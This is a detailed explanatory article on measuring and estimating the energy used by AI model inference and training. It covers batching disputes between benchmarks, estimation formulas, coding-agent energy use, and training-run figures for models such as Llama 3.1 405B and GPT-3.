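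TokenPowerBench reads sensors on the GPUs, processors and memory, and takes whole-server power from the server's management system or the rack's power unit. It also labels each reading as prefill or decode. Niu and colleagues used it to test models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on servers with four H100s each. In the Llama 3 family, energy per token rose 7.3-fold between the 1-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. This growth is sublinear, because the number of parameters grew 70-fold, although they call it "super-linear".

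AI Energy Score, run by the AI company Hugging Face, rates models by their energy per query on a range of tasks. It processes one request at a time for every model, so its figures are much higher than those from a busy server.

Yang and Armour relate energy to the quality of the answers, which none of these three benchmarks does. Among models that solved at least 80% of the study's competition mathematics problems, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. Switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. It lowered the score in eight of 44 comparisons, partly because the models ran out of tokens.

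### Llama 3.1 70B and the dispute over batch size

Published results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which several groups have measured, show the effect of batch size most clearly. The table uses figures collected in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by researchers at Microsoft. In all three measurements, the parameters were stored in 16 bits. The middle measurement is from *From Prompts to Power* (2025), a study by Caravaca and colleagues with more than 32,500 measurements.

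| Measurement | Wh per prompt | Prompts per kWh | How the server ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | 1.72 | about 580 | One request at a time, no dedicated serving software |
| *From Prompts to Power* | 0.08 | 12,500 | vLLM, 300-token answers |
| ML.ENERGY | 0.04 | 25,000 | vLLM with full batches, answers averaging 361 tokens |

Batching probably explains most of the 43-fold range. Yang and Armour found that handling one request at a time took on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as batching, and up to 18.5 times as much. The average difference would raise 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour to about 3,800. Serving software adds to the gap. Niu and colleagues found that vLLM and a similar program from Nvidia used 25% to 40% less energy per token than Transformers, a general-purpose library. The studies also used different numbers of GPUs, and ML.ENERGY's figure is a median while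 AI Energy Score's is a mean.

ML.ENERGY's figure is half that of *From Prompts to Power*, even though ML.ENERGY's answers were longer, so answer length does not explain the difference. Both figures are well below the 0.36 watt-hours in the worked example, which used throughput from tests with long reasoning. Short conversations leave room in memory for much larger batches.

The Microsoft researchers tried to convert these results to a common 8-bit basis. They left ML.ENERGY's 0.04 watt-hours unchanged, assuming that its four H100s at 16 bits were equivalent to eight at 8 bits. They divided the other two figures by 1.7, the average gain in throughput that Nvidia reports for 8-bit numbers, which reduces AI Energy Score's 1.72 watt-hours to 1.01. But Yang and Armour measured a saving of a quarter, which implies a factor of only about 1.4 on a full server, and Chung and colleagues found that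 8-bit versions used more energy in small batches. The original 1.72 watt-hours is therefore safer to quote, along with the conditions under which it was measured.

Testing one request at a time makes models easy to compare. The largest possible batch depends on the chip's memory, the length of the answers and how long users will wait, so two laboratories can choose different batch sizes. Using a single request mostly removes these choices. In Yang and Armour's single-request tests, each model's energy per token differed by at most 8% between mathematics and coding problems. Single-request testing also resembles how people run models on their own computers.

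In 2025, Chung and colleagues objected that AI Energy Score does not reflect how commercial services batch requests. They added that such benchmarks were not "fundamentally wrong", only designed for other purposes. The Microsoft researchers concluded that estimates made without batching overstate energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20. Microsoft sells AI services and benefits from lower figures, but independent measurements support the direction of its claim.

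A more serious problem is that batch size can change which model uses less energy. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but Chung and colleagues found that it can use less energy in large batches. Mini's key-value cache takes up three times as much memory, so fewer requests fit in memory at once. The operator of a busy service who tested one request at a time would therefore choose the wrong model. No single correction factor can fix this, because the energy penalty for running one request at a time ranged from a factor of 2.9 to 18.5 in Yang and Armour's tests.

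Tests with full batches don't match production either, because demand falls at night and operators keep machines in reserve. Google's own measurement includes those reserve machines. Yang and Armour warn against applying their figures to lighter loads. A full-batch result is therefore best treated as a lower bound for a commercial service running that model on that hardware.

Publishing energy figures at several batch sizes, as ML.ENERGY does, would be more useful because readers could pick the one closest to their own use. *Position: LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) recommends that researchers state the batching, context length and measurement boundary with any joules-per-token figure. With those details, someone who knows how busy a server is can make a reasonable estimate of its energy per response.

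## Estimating the energy of a commercial model from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can attach a meter to the servers that run their leading models. Outsiders can see how long a reply is, how quickly it arrives and what it costs, but must estimate the rest. One common method counts the arithmetic a reply needs and works out how long a chip would take to do it. Another divides a server's power by the number of tokens it produces each second.

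The two are easy to compare for an open model with published test results. Suppose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers a short question with 500 tokens, nearly 400 words, on a server with eight H100 GPUs and 8-bit parameters. The server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. If it draws 70% of that when busy, and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2, the total is 8.57 kilowatts for the server, or 1,071 watts per GPU.

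### Counting the arithmetic

Epoch AI used this method for ChatGPT in February 2025. Applied to Llama, it has three steps:

1. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Llama uses all 405 billion, so 500 tokens take 500 × 2 × 405 billion, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP.
2. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that chips serving a chatbot reach 10% of their maximum, so the reply takes about two seconds of one GPU's time.
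3. Two seconds at 1,071 watts is about 2,170 joules, or 0.60 watt-hours.

As a formula:

Energy = (2 × active parameters × output tokens) ÷ (maximum FLOP per second × utilisation) × power per GPU × PUE

Epoch AI based its 10% utilisation figure partly on prices. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour, so generating a million tokens with Llama 405B would have cost 22 cents at full utilisation. Companies charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their utilisation was about 6%, and if they made a profit, it was higher.

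### Dividing up a server's power

The second method needs no parameter count:

Energy = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second for the whole server

Nvidia's documentation gives a throughput of 3,662 tokens a second for this model and server, with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At that rate, 500 tokens take 0.137 seconds of the whole server's time and use 0.33 watt-hours. A paper on the Llama-Nemotron models reports only 2,050 tokens a second for the same model, number of chips, precision, and input and output lengths, which gives 0.58 watt-hours. Both throughputs come from the data behind *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, in which Felipe Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft apply this method to five open models.

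The estimates of 0.33 and 0.60 watt-hours differ because they use different utilisations. The eight GPUs work at about 18% of their maximum when producing 3,662 tokens a second, and at about 10%, the value Epoch AI assumed, when producing 2,050. The throughput method is therefore the same calculation as Epoch AI's, with a measured utilisation instead of an assumed one. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 watt-hours for the GPUs alone on replies averaging 367 tokens. Scaling that to 500 tokens and multiplying by 1.7 for the rest of the system gives about 0.49 watt-hours, which is between the two estimates.

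The two methods' estimates differ much more for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so counting arithmetic and assuming 10% utilisation gives 0.055 watt-hours for 500 tokens. But its published throughput was 1,300 tokens a second on ten H100s, which gives 1.1 watt-hours, 20 times as much. At that throughput, the chips were doing useful arithmetic at about 0.5% of their maximum rate.

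Memory traffic is the likely reason. According to the H100 energy figures used in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026), fetching a 16-bit parameter from memory takes about 180 times as much energy as the two operations that use it. Different tokens in a batch need different experts, so the chips still fetch most of the parameters, but each fetch serves fewer tokens. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4o and most other leading models have this mixture-of-experts design. Throughput data would therefore be the better basis for an estimate, but AI companies don't publish it for their own models, so an outsider has to use an open model as a stand-in.

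### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from the 0.60 watt-hours above and changes one assumption at a time. The ranges for reply length, server power and PUE come from Oviedo and colleagues. The lowest parameter count is DeepSeek's, and the utilisation range is illustrative.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Energy (Wh) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 to 405 billion | 0.06 to 0.60 | 11 |
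| Output tokens | 500 | 129 to 618 | 0.16 to 0.74 | 4.8 |
| Utilisation | 10% | 20% to 5% | 0.30 to 1.20 | 4 |
| Server power, share of maximum | 70% | 40% to 90% | 0.34 to 0.77 | 2.3 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.05 to 1.40 | 0.53 to 0.70 | 1.3 |

PUE, the value that companies publish most readily, hardly affects the estimate. The number of active parameters affects it most, though less than the table shows, because utilisation falls in models that use few of their parameters at a time. An estimate for GPT-4o that assumes too many active parameters and too high a utilisation can still be close to correct, because the errors offset each other.

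The table and the simple formula both leave out the length of the prompt. When Nvidia tested the same Llama server with 5,000 tokens of input instead of 500, and shorter outputs, throughput fell to 579 output tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-token reply would use 2.1 watt-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o rises from 0.3 watt-hours for a short question to 2.5 with 10,000 tokens of input and 40 with 100,000, because the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the length. The last figure may be too high. Google offers models that accept more than a million tokens, which suggests that developers have found more efficient ways to process long inputs.

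### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate of about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request was based on the research firm SemiAnalysis's calculation of ChatGPT's computing costs. SemiAnalysis assumed a 175-billion-parameter model running on A100 chips, and a typical request with 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. De Vries then assumed that the servers drew their maximum power. Nobody outside OpenAI had much better information at the time, but 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, far longer than most replies.

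In 2025, Epoch AI replaced these inputs with 500 output tokens, 100 billion active parameters and the newer H100 GPU running at 70% of maximum power, which gave an estimate of 0.3 watt-hours. The shorter reply alone lowers the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI also chose several values on the high side. For example, real chatbot replies in one large collection averaged fewer than 270 tokens. Other plausible inputs gave results from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

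Three months later, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated that a short GPT-4o prompt with a 300-token reply uses 0.42 watt-hours. They timed responses from OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs use the model, instead of assuming a chip speed. Per token, their estimate is more than twice Epoch AI's.

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft (*Joule*, 2026) used ranges instead of single values. They drew 10,000 random combinations of reply length, server power and PUE for three open models with over 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60. The median is close to Epoch AI's estimate partly by luck, because Epoch AI assumed a 500-token reply from a fairly small model, while Oviedo and colleagues assumed a median of 300 tokens from larger ones. Their medians for individual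 models also differ, at 0.39 for Llama 405B and 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1, so the estimate for a commercial model depends on which of these it resembles.

Ostrovsky's July 2026 figure of 0.6 watt-hours includes a share of development energy, so it does not show that serving a reply now takes twice as much energy as before.

### Response time as a proxy for energy

Jegham and colleagues' method is appealing because anyone can time a commercial model. Their formula is:

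Energy = (wait for the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × the request's share of server power × PUE

Jegham and colleagues use the tokens per second that one user receives, whereas Oviedo and colleagues use the output of the whole server. To convert one user's waiting time into energy, Jegham and colleagues need to know how many requests the server processes together, which they cannot determine from timing. They assume eight, arguing that replies usually start within a second, which is consistent with batches of 4 to 16.

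The result depends heavily on the assumed batch size. Raising it from eight to 16 lowers the GPT-4o estimate by 43%. If each further doubling lowered the estimate by the same percentage, it would fall from 0.42 watt-hours at a batch size of eight to about 0.08 at 64.

A slower reply can use less energy than a faster one, because larger batches lengthen the wait but cut the energy per reply. A formula that estimates energy from response time and assumes a fixed batch size would give the slower reply a higher estimate.

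Some of the study's own results look like errors of this kind. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but the estimates for a short prompt are 1.10 and 0.25 watt-hours, respectively. The study assigns both models the same hardware and PUE, so the difference comes from how fast the hosting companies' services responded. The estimate for Llama 405B is 1.99 watt-hours, more than five times what ML.ENERGY's measurement implies after adding the energy used by the rest of the system.

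The estimate for GPT-4o mini is also doubtful. The model responded slowly, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI runs it on older A100 chips and that it uses as much energy as the full GPT-4o on short prompts. Epoch AI notes that the slow responses could have another cause, because a company can serve a model more cheaply by generating tokens more slowly. OpenAI also charged less than a tenth as much for the mini version as for GPT-4o, which makes equal energy use seem unlikely.

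Timing is more useful for comparing a long reply with a short one from the same service at the same time of day, because the unknown batch size is then roughly the same for both. It is a poor way to rank models from different companies.

### Whether outside estimates are 4 to 20 times too high

Oviedo and colleagues say that estimates without batching, including those from AI Energy Score and the International Energy Agency, are 4 to 20 times too high. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x22B, the agency estimated about 1.25 watt-hours, while Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.06. For DeepSeek-R1, the agency estimated 2.25 watt-hours and they estimated 0.63.

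This criticism is sound for those estimates but not for outside estimates in general. Epoch AI's 0.3 and Jegham and colleagues' 0.42 for GPT-4o both fall within the Microsoft team's range.

Besides the authors' interest as Microsoft employees, the main objection to their method is that it assumes well-run servers. The throughputs come from tests on fully loaded machines, and the main result leaves out idle and spare servers. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, refitted a similar formula to measurements of 13 open models and found an average error of 63%. They tested single GPUs, however, and the Microsoft team did not design its formula for those, so the error is only modest evidence against the original results.

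If real servers reached only a third of the tested throughput while drawing the same power, the median of 0.31 watt-hours would rise to 0.93, still well below de Vries's 3. The agency's figure for Mixtral would be about seven times too high instead of 20, and its figure for DeepSeek-R1 would be roughly right. Google's measured 0.24 watt-hours, which includes idle machines, also suggests that the low estimates are realistic for ordinary chat, though Google is an operator too.

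As with Google's prompts, multiplying the median by the number of queries doesn't give a reliable total. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each. This average is higher than their median partly because they add 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking.

### Reasoning, images and video

When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median reply length to 5,000 tokens, to represent models that reason at length, the median energy per query rose 13-fold to 3.91 watt-hours, with the middle half of results between 2.15 and 7.05. If 10% of one billion queries were like this, total energy would more than double, from 0.73 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

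These figures are probably too low for very long replies. The test data stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and the model assumes that throughput stays constant beyond that point. In practice, energy per token keeps rising as the key-value cache grows, which Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues express in a formula:

Energy per output token = *a* × (input ÷ output) + *b* × (input + output ÷ 2) + *c*

Input and output are measured in tokens. The *a* term is the energy for reading the prompt, spread over the reply. The *b* term is the energy for reading the cache, which grows as the reply gets longer, and *c* is the energy for the fixed work on each token. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the model's design. The formula had an average error of 12% across the 13 models.

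By this formula, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, uses 25 times as much energy when its reasoning lengthens from 2,048 to 11,896 tokens. Its score on a mathematics competition rises from 3% to 46% over the same range.

Few measurements of long replies exist, and some need careful interpretation. The 20.9 watt-hours that Oviedo and colleagues list for DeepSeek-R1 is based on a measurement of 7.45 watt-hours on newer B200 chips. They multiplied it by 2.8 because the B200 has 2.8 times the H100's throughput, but the B200 also draws more power. ML.ENERGY's typical energy saving of 35% for the B200 would imply about 11.5 watt-hours on an H100, close to the median of 10.6 that Oviedo and colleagues modelled. Bahi's central value of 4.7 watt-hours for a reasoning answer is also weaker than it looks, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues and depend on response times.

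Neither token-based method works for most image and video generators, which refine a whole picture or clip over many steps. Bahi's figure of 1.2 watt-hours for an image is based on three estimates, with a range from 0.63 to 13. The figure for a short video clip is 124 watt-hours, with a range from 4.3, for a 13-billion-parameter model on one H100, to 944, for a version of the open model CogVideoX. All the video figures are for open models at modest resolutions, and no company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video generator.

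### Coding agents

A coding agent sends the model a new request each time it reads a file, runs a test or edits code, and each request includes the conversation so far. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite data on GitHub's Copilot agent, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context and only 247 tokens of output. The server has already processed about 63,000 of those context tokens and cached the results.

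Caching avoids most of the work of processing the context again, but the chips still have to read the cache for every token they generate. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the same formula gives 138 joules for a request with 5,000 tokens of context. With 68,000 tokens, it gives 1,788 joules without caching and 669 with it. An estimate based only on output length would give the same figure for all three requests.

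Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated energy use from records of his own work with Anthropic's Claude Code. He combined Epoch AI's energy figure for a typical query with the ratios between Anthropic's prices for different kinds of token, according to *WFDB-x* (2026), a software paper that reuses the method. This gave the per-token values quoted earlier from Bahi's database, in which an output token takes 50 times as much energy as a cached one. The method assumes that prices follow energy use, which may not be true, since prices also reflect profit and competition. Couch's daily use came to about 1,300 watt-hours according to Hunner (2026), or 4,400 typical queries according to Willison (2026).

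The most detailed record is in Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*. One engineer's Claude Code sessions over ten weeks used nearly a billion tokens for 752 tasks, and 95% of those were cached tokens that the model read again. The team estimated the energy in two ways:

- EcoLogits, an open-source estimator by Rincé and Banse, multiplies output tokens by an energy per token that depends on the model's active parameters and the batch size. It then adds the rest of the server and the PUE. It ignores input and gave 9.9 kilowatt-hours.
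- The team's own method, which counts the reading of cached tokens, gave 248 kilowatt-hours, with a range from 105 to 585.

Couch's values, applied to the same token counts, give about 63 kilowatt-hours.

The EcoLogits estimate is almost certainly too low for this kind of work, because it assigns the same GPU energy to a request with 300,000 tokens of context as to one with none. But 248 may well be too high. About 90% of it comes from reading the cache, and the team calibrated that part of its model on requests with only 500 tokens of input. Using a standard H100 value for the energy of reading memory would cut the total to about a third. Vartziotis and colleagues place their own figures towards the high end of what is plausible. Nobody has metered the servers, so the true figure could be several times lower than 248.

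Other studies from 2026 cover single tasks. *AgentStop* (2026) measured a small open model on a consumer device and found that a failed attempt to fix a software bug used about 3 watt-hours. The longest runs made 50 to 60 model calls. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimated commercial models' energy from token counts on a similar set of bugs. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed his own use of agents in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. His result was 150 watt-hours, which Fast Company Middle East reports as 600 times the energy of a chatbot query, though it misprints the unit as kilowatt-hours.

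| Task | Energy per task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failed bug fix, small model on a consumer device | 3 Wh | Measured, *AgentStop* |
| Bug fix, GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 Wh | Token counts, *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* |
| Bug fix, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 Wh | Token counts, same study |
| Bug fix, Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 Wh | Token counts, same study |
| Hausfather's median agent prompt | 150 Wh (60 to 290) | Token counts, in Bahi |
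| The engineer's average task | 13 Wh | EcoLogits |
| The same task | 83 Wh | Couch's values |
| The same task | 330 Wh | Vartziotis and colleagues |

Much of Hausfather's range comes from uncertainty about the energy needed to read a cached token. He assumed it was 1% to 25% of the energy of processing a new one, and no provider has disclosed the real figure. Success rates also affect comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.6 used 18 times as much energy per attempt as GPT-4.1-mini, but it fixed 69% of the bugs, compared with about a quarter for the smaller model. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore used about 60 watt-hours per bug fixed, and GPT-4.1-mini used about 9.

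### Why chat figures say little about heavy users

Using a chatbot a few times a day takes very little electricity. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would need to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. But that calculation does not apply when some of the messages are instructions to an agent.

Bahi describes a mixed day of 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, a question about a long document, two images and one agent task. Multiplying these 27 requests by 0.34 watt-hours gives about 9 watt-hours. Using Bahi's separate values for each kind of request gives 176 watt-hours, 85% of it from the single agent task. For a full day of work with coding agents, the central value is 2,150 watt-hours, about as much as 6,300 short answers.

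Estimates of energy use vary widely even for someone known to be a heavy user. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study would use 43 kilowatt-hours in a working year according to EcoLogits' figures, or 0.4% of an average American household's annual electricity, but 1,070 kilowatt-hours, or 10%, according to the study's own figures.

Working habits also make a large difference to energy use. Much of the engineer's context was left over from earlier tasks in the same session, and the team estimates that starting each task in a new session would have cut the energy by up to 61% with the same number of prompts. Even detailed logs can be incomplete. When Claude Code handed a job to a subagent, a separate copy of the assistant, the main log recorded only the subagent's last call and missed about 90% of its tokens. Correcting this raised the energy estimate by only about 5% because many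 of the subagent calls went to a smaller model, but the increase would be larger for someone whose subagents run on a large model.

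## Calculating the energy of training

The energy used by a training run is in some ways easier to estimate than the energy used by a model's reply. Thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks, so estimators don't have to divide a server's power among many users' requests, and some developers publish how long the chips ran. Still, one famous estimate was 88 times too high because outsiders misjudged how much computation the project involved.

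Two formulas cover most published estimates:

Energy = accelerator-hours × average power per accelerator × PUE

Energy = total FLOP ÷ achieved FLOP per joule

Accelerator-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The power per chip should include its share of the power used by the processors, memory and network switches. The second formula is for estimators who know the amount of computation but not the hours. To find the achieved FLOP per joule, they divide the speed each chip reached in practice by the product of the power per chip and the PUE.

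If the developer hasn't published the total FLOP either, outsiders usually estimate it by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, as in inference, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both formulas

Meta published the inputs for both formulas. The *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers the whole family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text.

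With the first formula, the result depends on what the power figure includes:

| Power per GPU | Watts | Energy for 30.84 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPU alone, at its rated maximum | 700 | 21.6 GWh |
| 600 W, plus 30% for the rest of the server and network, PUE 1.08 | 842 | 26.0 GWh |
| 75% of 700 W, multiplied by 2.03 for other hardware, PUE 1.2 | 1,279 | 39.4 GWh |

The first row uses the wattage on Meta's model card. The second uses values from *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), whose experiments ran on a supercomputer in Barcelona. The third uses the multipliers that Epoch AI applied to Grok 4. An eight-GPU H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. At the same 75% of maximum power and the same PUE, training would use about 35 GWh, not counting the switches that connect servers, so the true figure is probably closer to 39 GWh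 than to 22 GWh.

The second formula uses the speed of the GPUs, which Meta's engineers reported as about 400 trillion FLOP a second per GPU during most of the run, or 41% of the chip's maximum. Dividing that speed by 1,279 watts gives 3.1 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The formula then gives 33.8 GWh for the run, 14% less than the 39.4 GWh from the first formula.

Both calculations use the same power, so their results differ only because the GPU-hours differ. At 400 trillion FLOP a second, the computation would take 26.4 million GPU-hours, 4.4 million fewer than Meta counted. Interruptions explain much of the difference. During one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults, and a single failed GPU could force all 16,000 or so to restart. Meta's engineers reported that over 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. A loss of 10% would raise the estimate to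 29.3 million GPU-hours. Later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions, may account for the rest, because the FLOP budget covers only pre-training.

Using the chip's maximum speed is a worse mistake. An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, and using that speed would give 10.7 million hours, about a third of the real total.

Many teams don't reach the 40% utilisation that outsiders often assume. *BYOD* (2026) checked this assumption against LLaDA, a model whose developers had published their GPU-hours. At 40%, the formula predicted 77,519 GPU-hours, but the developers had used 130,000, which implies a utilisation of about 24%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for an Italian model. Failures can add more time. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's OPT-175B should have taken about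 25 days to train at its measured speed but took 57.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP on 2026 hardware

Recent frontier models take around 10^26 FLOP to train. Nvidia's B200 can perform up to 2,250 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and is rated at 1,000 watts, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). If the other ratios are the same as in Epoch AI's H100 calculation, each B200 accounts for about 1,830 watts.

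The hard part is choosing the utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes training on the related B300 chip, which has the same maximum speed. Utilisation was 21% while the run was steady but averaged 18% overall because the system needed time to warm up after each restart.

| Chip and utilisation | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% | 69 million | 89 GWh |
| B200, 40% | 31 million | 56 GWh |
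| B200, 21% | 59 million | 107 GWh |
| B200, 18% | 69 million | 125 GWh |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 55 to 125 GWh. For comparison, 9,400 average American households use about 100 GWh in a year. The newer chip saves more than a third of the energy if its utilisation matches Llama's. At Beam's average utilisation, it does only slightly more work per second than a highly utilised H100 but draws 43% more power. The top of the range may be somewhat too high, because chips draw less power when they are less heavily used. Training in 8-bit numbers would lower all of these figures if the software could keep the chips busy at the higher speed.

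### How early estimates went wrong

The best-known training figure comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They measured the power that several language models drew on ordinary GPUs, then multiplied it by the training times in the original papers and by a PUE of 1.58. One of their cases was a neural architecture search, in which Google researchers had trained many variants of a translation model to find a better design.

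The Google researchers reported 979 million training steps. A standard model took ten hours to train for 300,000 steps on one of Google's chips, and Strubell and colleagues used this rate to convert the total into 274,120 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. At 1,515 watts, this came to 656 megawatt-hours (MWh) and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

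The calculation was arithmetically correct but used the wrong number of hours. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a paper mostly by Google staff, explained that the search had used a small stand-in task and that only the best designs went on to full-size training. Overlooking this made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average data centre. Google's more efficient chips and buildings accounted for the rest of the 88-fold difference. The search actually used 7.5 MWh.

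Newspapers also wrongly presented the estimate for the search as the energy needed to train one model. In the 2019 study, training a single large translation model took 201 kilowatt-hours, about 1/3,300 of the estimate for the search. Strubell and colleagues had listed the two figures separately. They had based their estimate for the search on what the Google researchers published, and Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that the original paper didn't make the stand-in task obvious.

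The 2021 paper also contained the first detailed account of the energy used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had measured an average power of 330 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server, and a speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP a second per GPU. With 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days at a PUE of 1.1, the run used 1,287 MWh. The number of GPU-hours almost exactly equals the total FLOP divided by the measured speed, so the 14.8 days may have been calculated rather than logged. If so, the energy figure omits time lost to failures.

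For BLOOM, an open model of nearly the same size, *BLOOM* (2022) reports 433 MWh. Its developers estimated that electricity for the training itself caused 25 tonnes of emissions, idle equipment and the wider computing cluster caused 45, and manufacturing the equipment caused 11. Dividing the 45 tonnes by the French grid's 0.057 kilograms per kilowatt-hour gives about 790 MWh, nearly twice the energy of the training run. A utilisation-based estimate would have left out those 790 MWh.

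### Grok 4 and recent disclosures

Epoch AI used the accelerator-hours formula to estimate the energy used to train Grok 4. It started from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much the company had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. At 1,279 watts per H100, this gives about 315 GWh, which Epoch AI publishes as 310 GWh.

The multipliers for power are unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, but the assumed number of hours could be. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports that Stanford researchers put the training emissions at 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000. If both had assumed the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, Stanford's figure would imply about 149 GWh.

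Publicly funded projects disclose more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October report on a family of open Swiss models, multiplies logged GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip module. The main training stages used about 2 million GPU-hours, which gives an estimate of 1.1 GWh. This is much less than the 5 GWh for Apertus 1.0 because the team continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch. Neither figure includes cooling or other building overheads.

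Mistral, a French AI company, published a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model in 2025. Willison reported that the company found emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That total combines training with 18 months of use, so it can't be compared with a figure for training alone.

Some outsiders estimate the training energy of leading commercial models from guessed parameter counts. Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, gave 102 GWh for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 GWh for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They present these as rough orders of magnitude, but the errors may be larger than that. Their method gives 0.16 GWh for Llama 3.1 70B, while Meta lists 7 million H100-hours for that model, which is 4.9 GWh for the GPUs alone, 30 times as much. When no better figure is available, Pachot and Petit assume 20 training tokens per parameter, which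 would mean 1.4 trillion tokens for this model, but Meta used about 15 trillion. The 80-fold difference between the GPT-5.2 and Gemini estimates may therefore come more from the assumptions than from differences between the models.

### What a figure for the final run leaves out

Developers try out many designs before the final training run. Strubell and colleagues checked the logs from one of their own projects, which developed a small language-analysis model, and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, but the whole project took 239,942, about 2,000 times as many. That ratio would be too expensive for a model that takes months to train, so large developers run most of their experiments at a smaller scale.

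The best evidence for large developers comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training FLOP, an assumed utilisation and the price of renting a GPU, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

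| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, since about 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model that could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Even so, all three companies spent less than a quarter of the money on final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

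These are shares of spending, and the shares of energy may differ. Chips sit idle between jobs more often during experimental work, and an idle chip costs the same to rent but draws less power. Final runs could therefore take a larger share of energy than of spending. For comparison, the *Apertus 1.5* project received 9 million GPU-hours in all, and its logged production runs used about 2 million of them, or 22%.

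Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, makes FLOP-based estimates less reliable. The model generates many long answers before each update, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. *EngGPT2* shows a similar drop across post-training as a whole. Its chips averaged 65.5 trillion FLOP a second in pre-training and about 25 trillion in post-training, so each operation took 2.6 times as long. Applying the pre-training speed to all of a reasoning model's FLOP would therefore underestimate the energy used.

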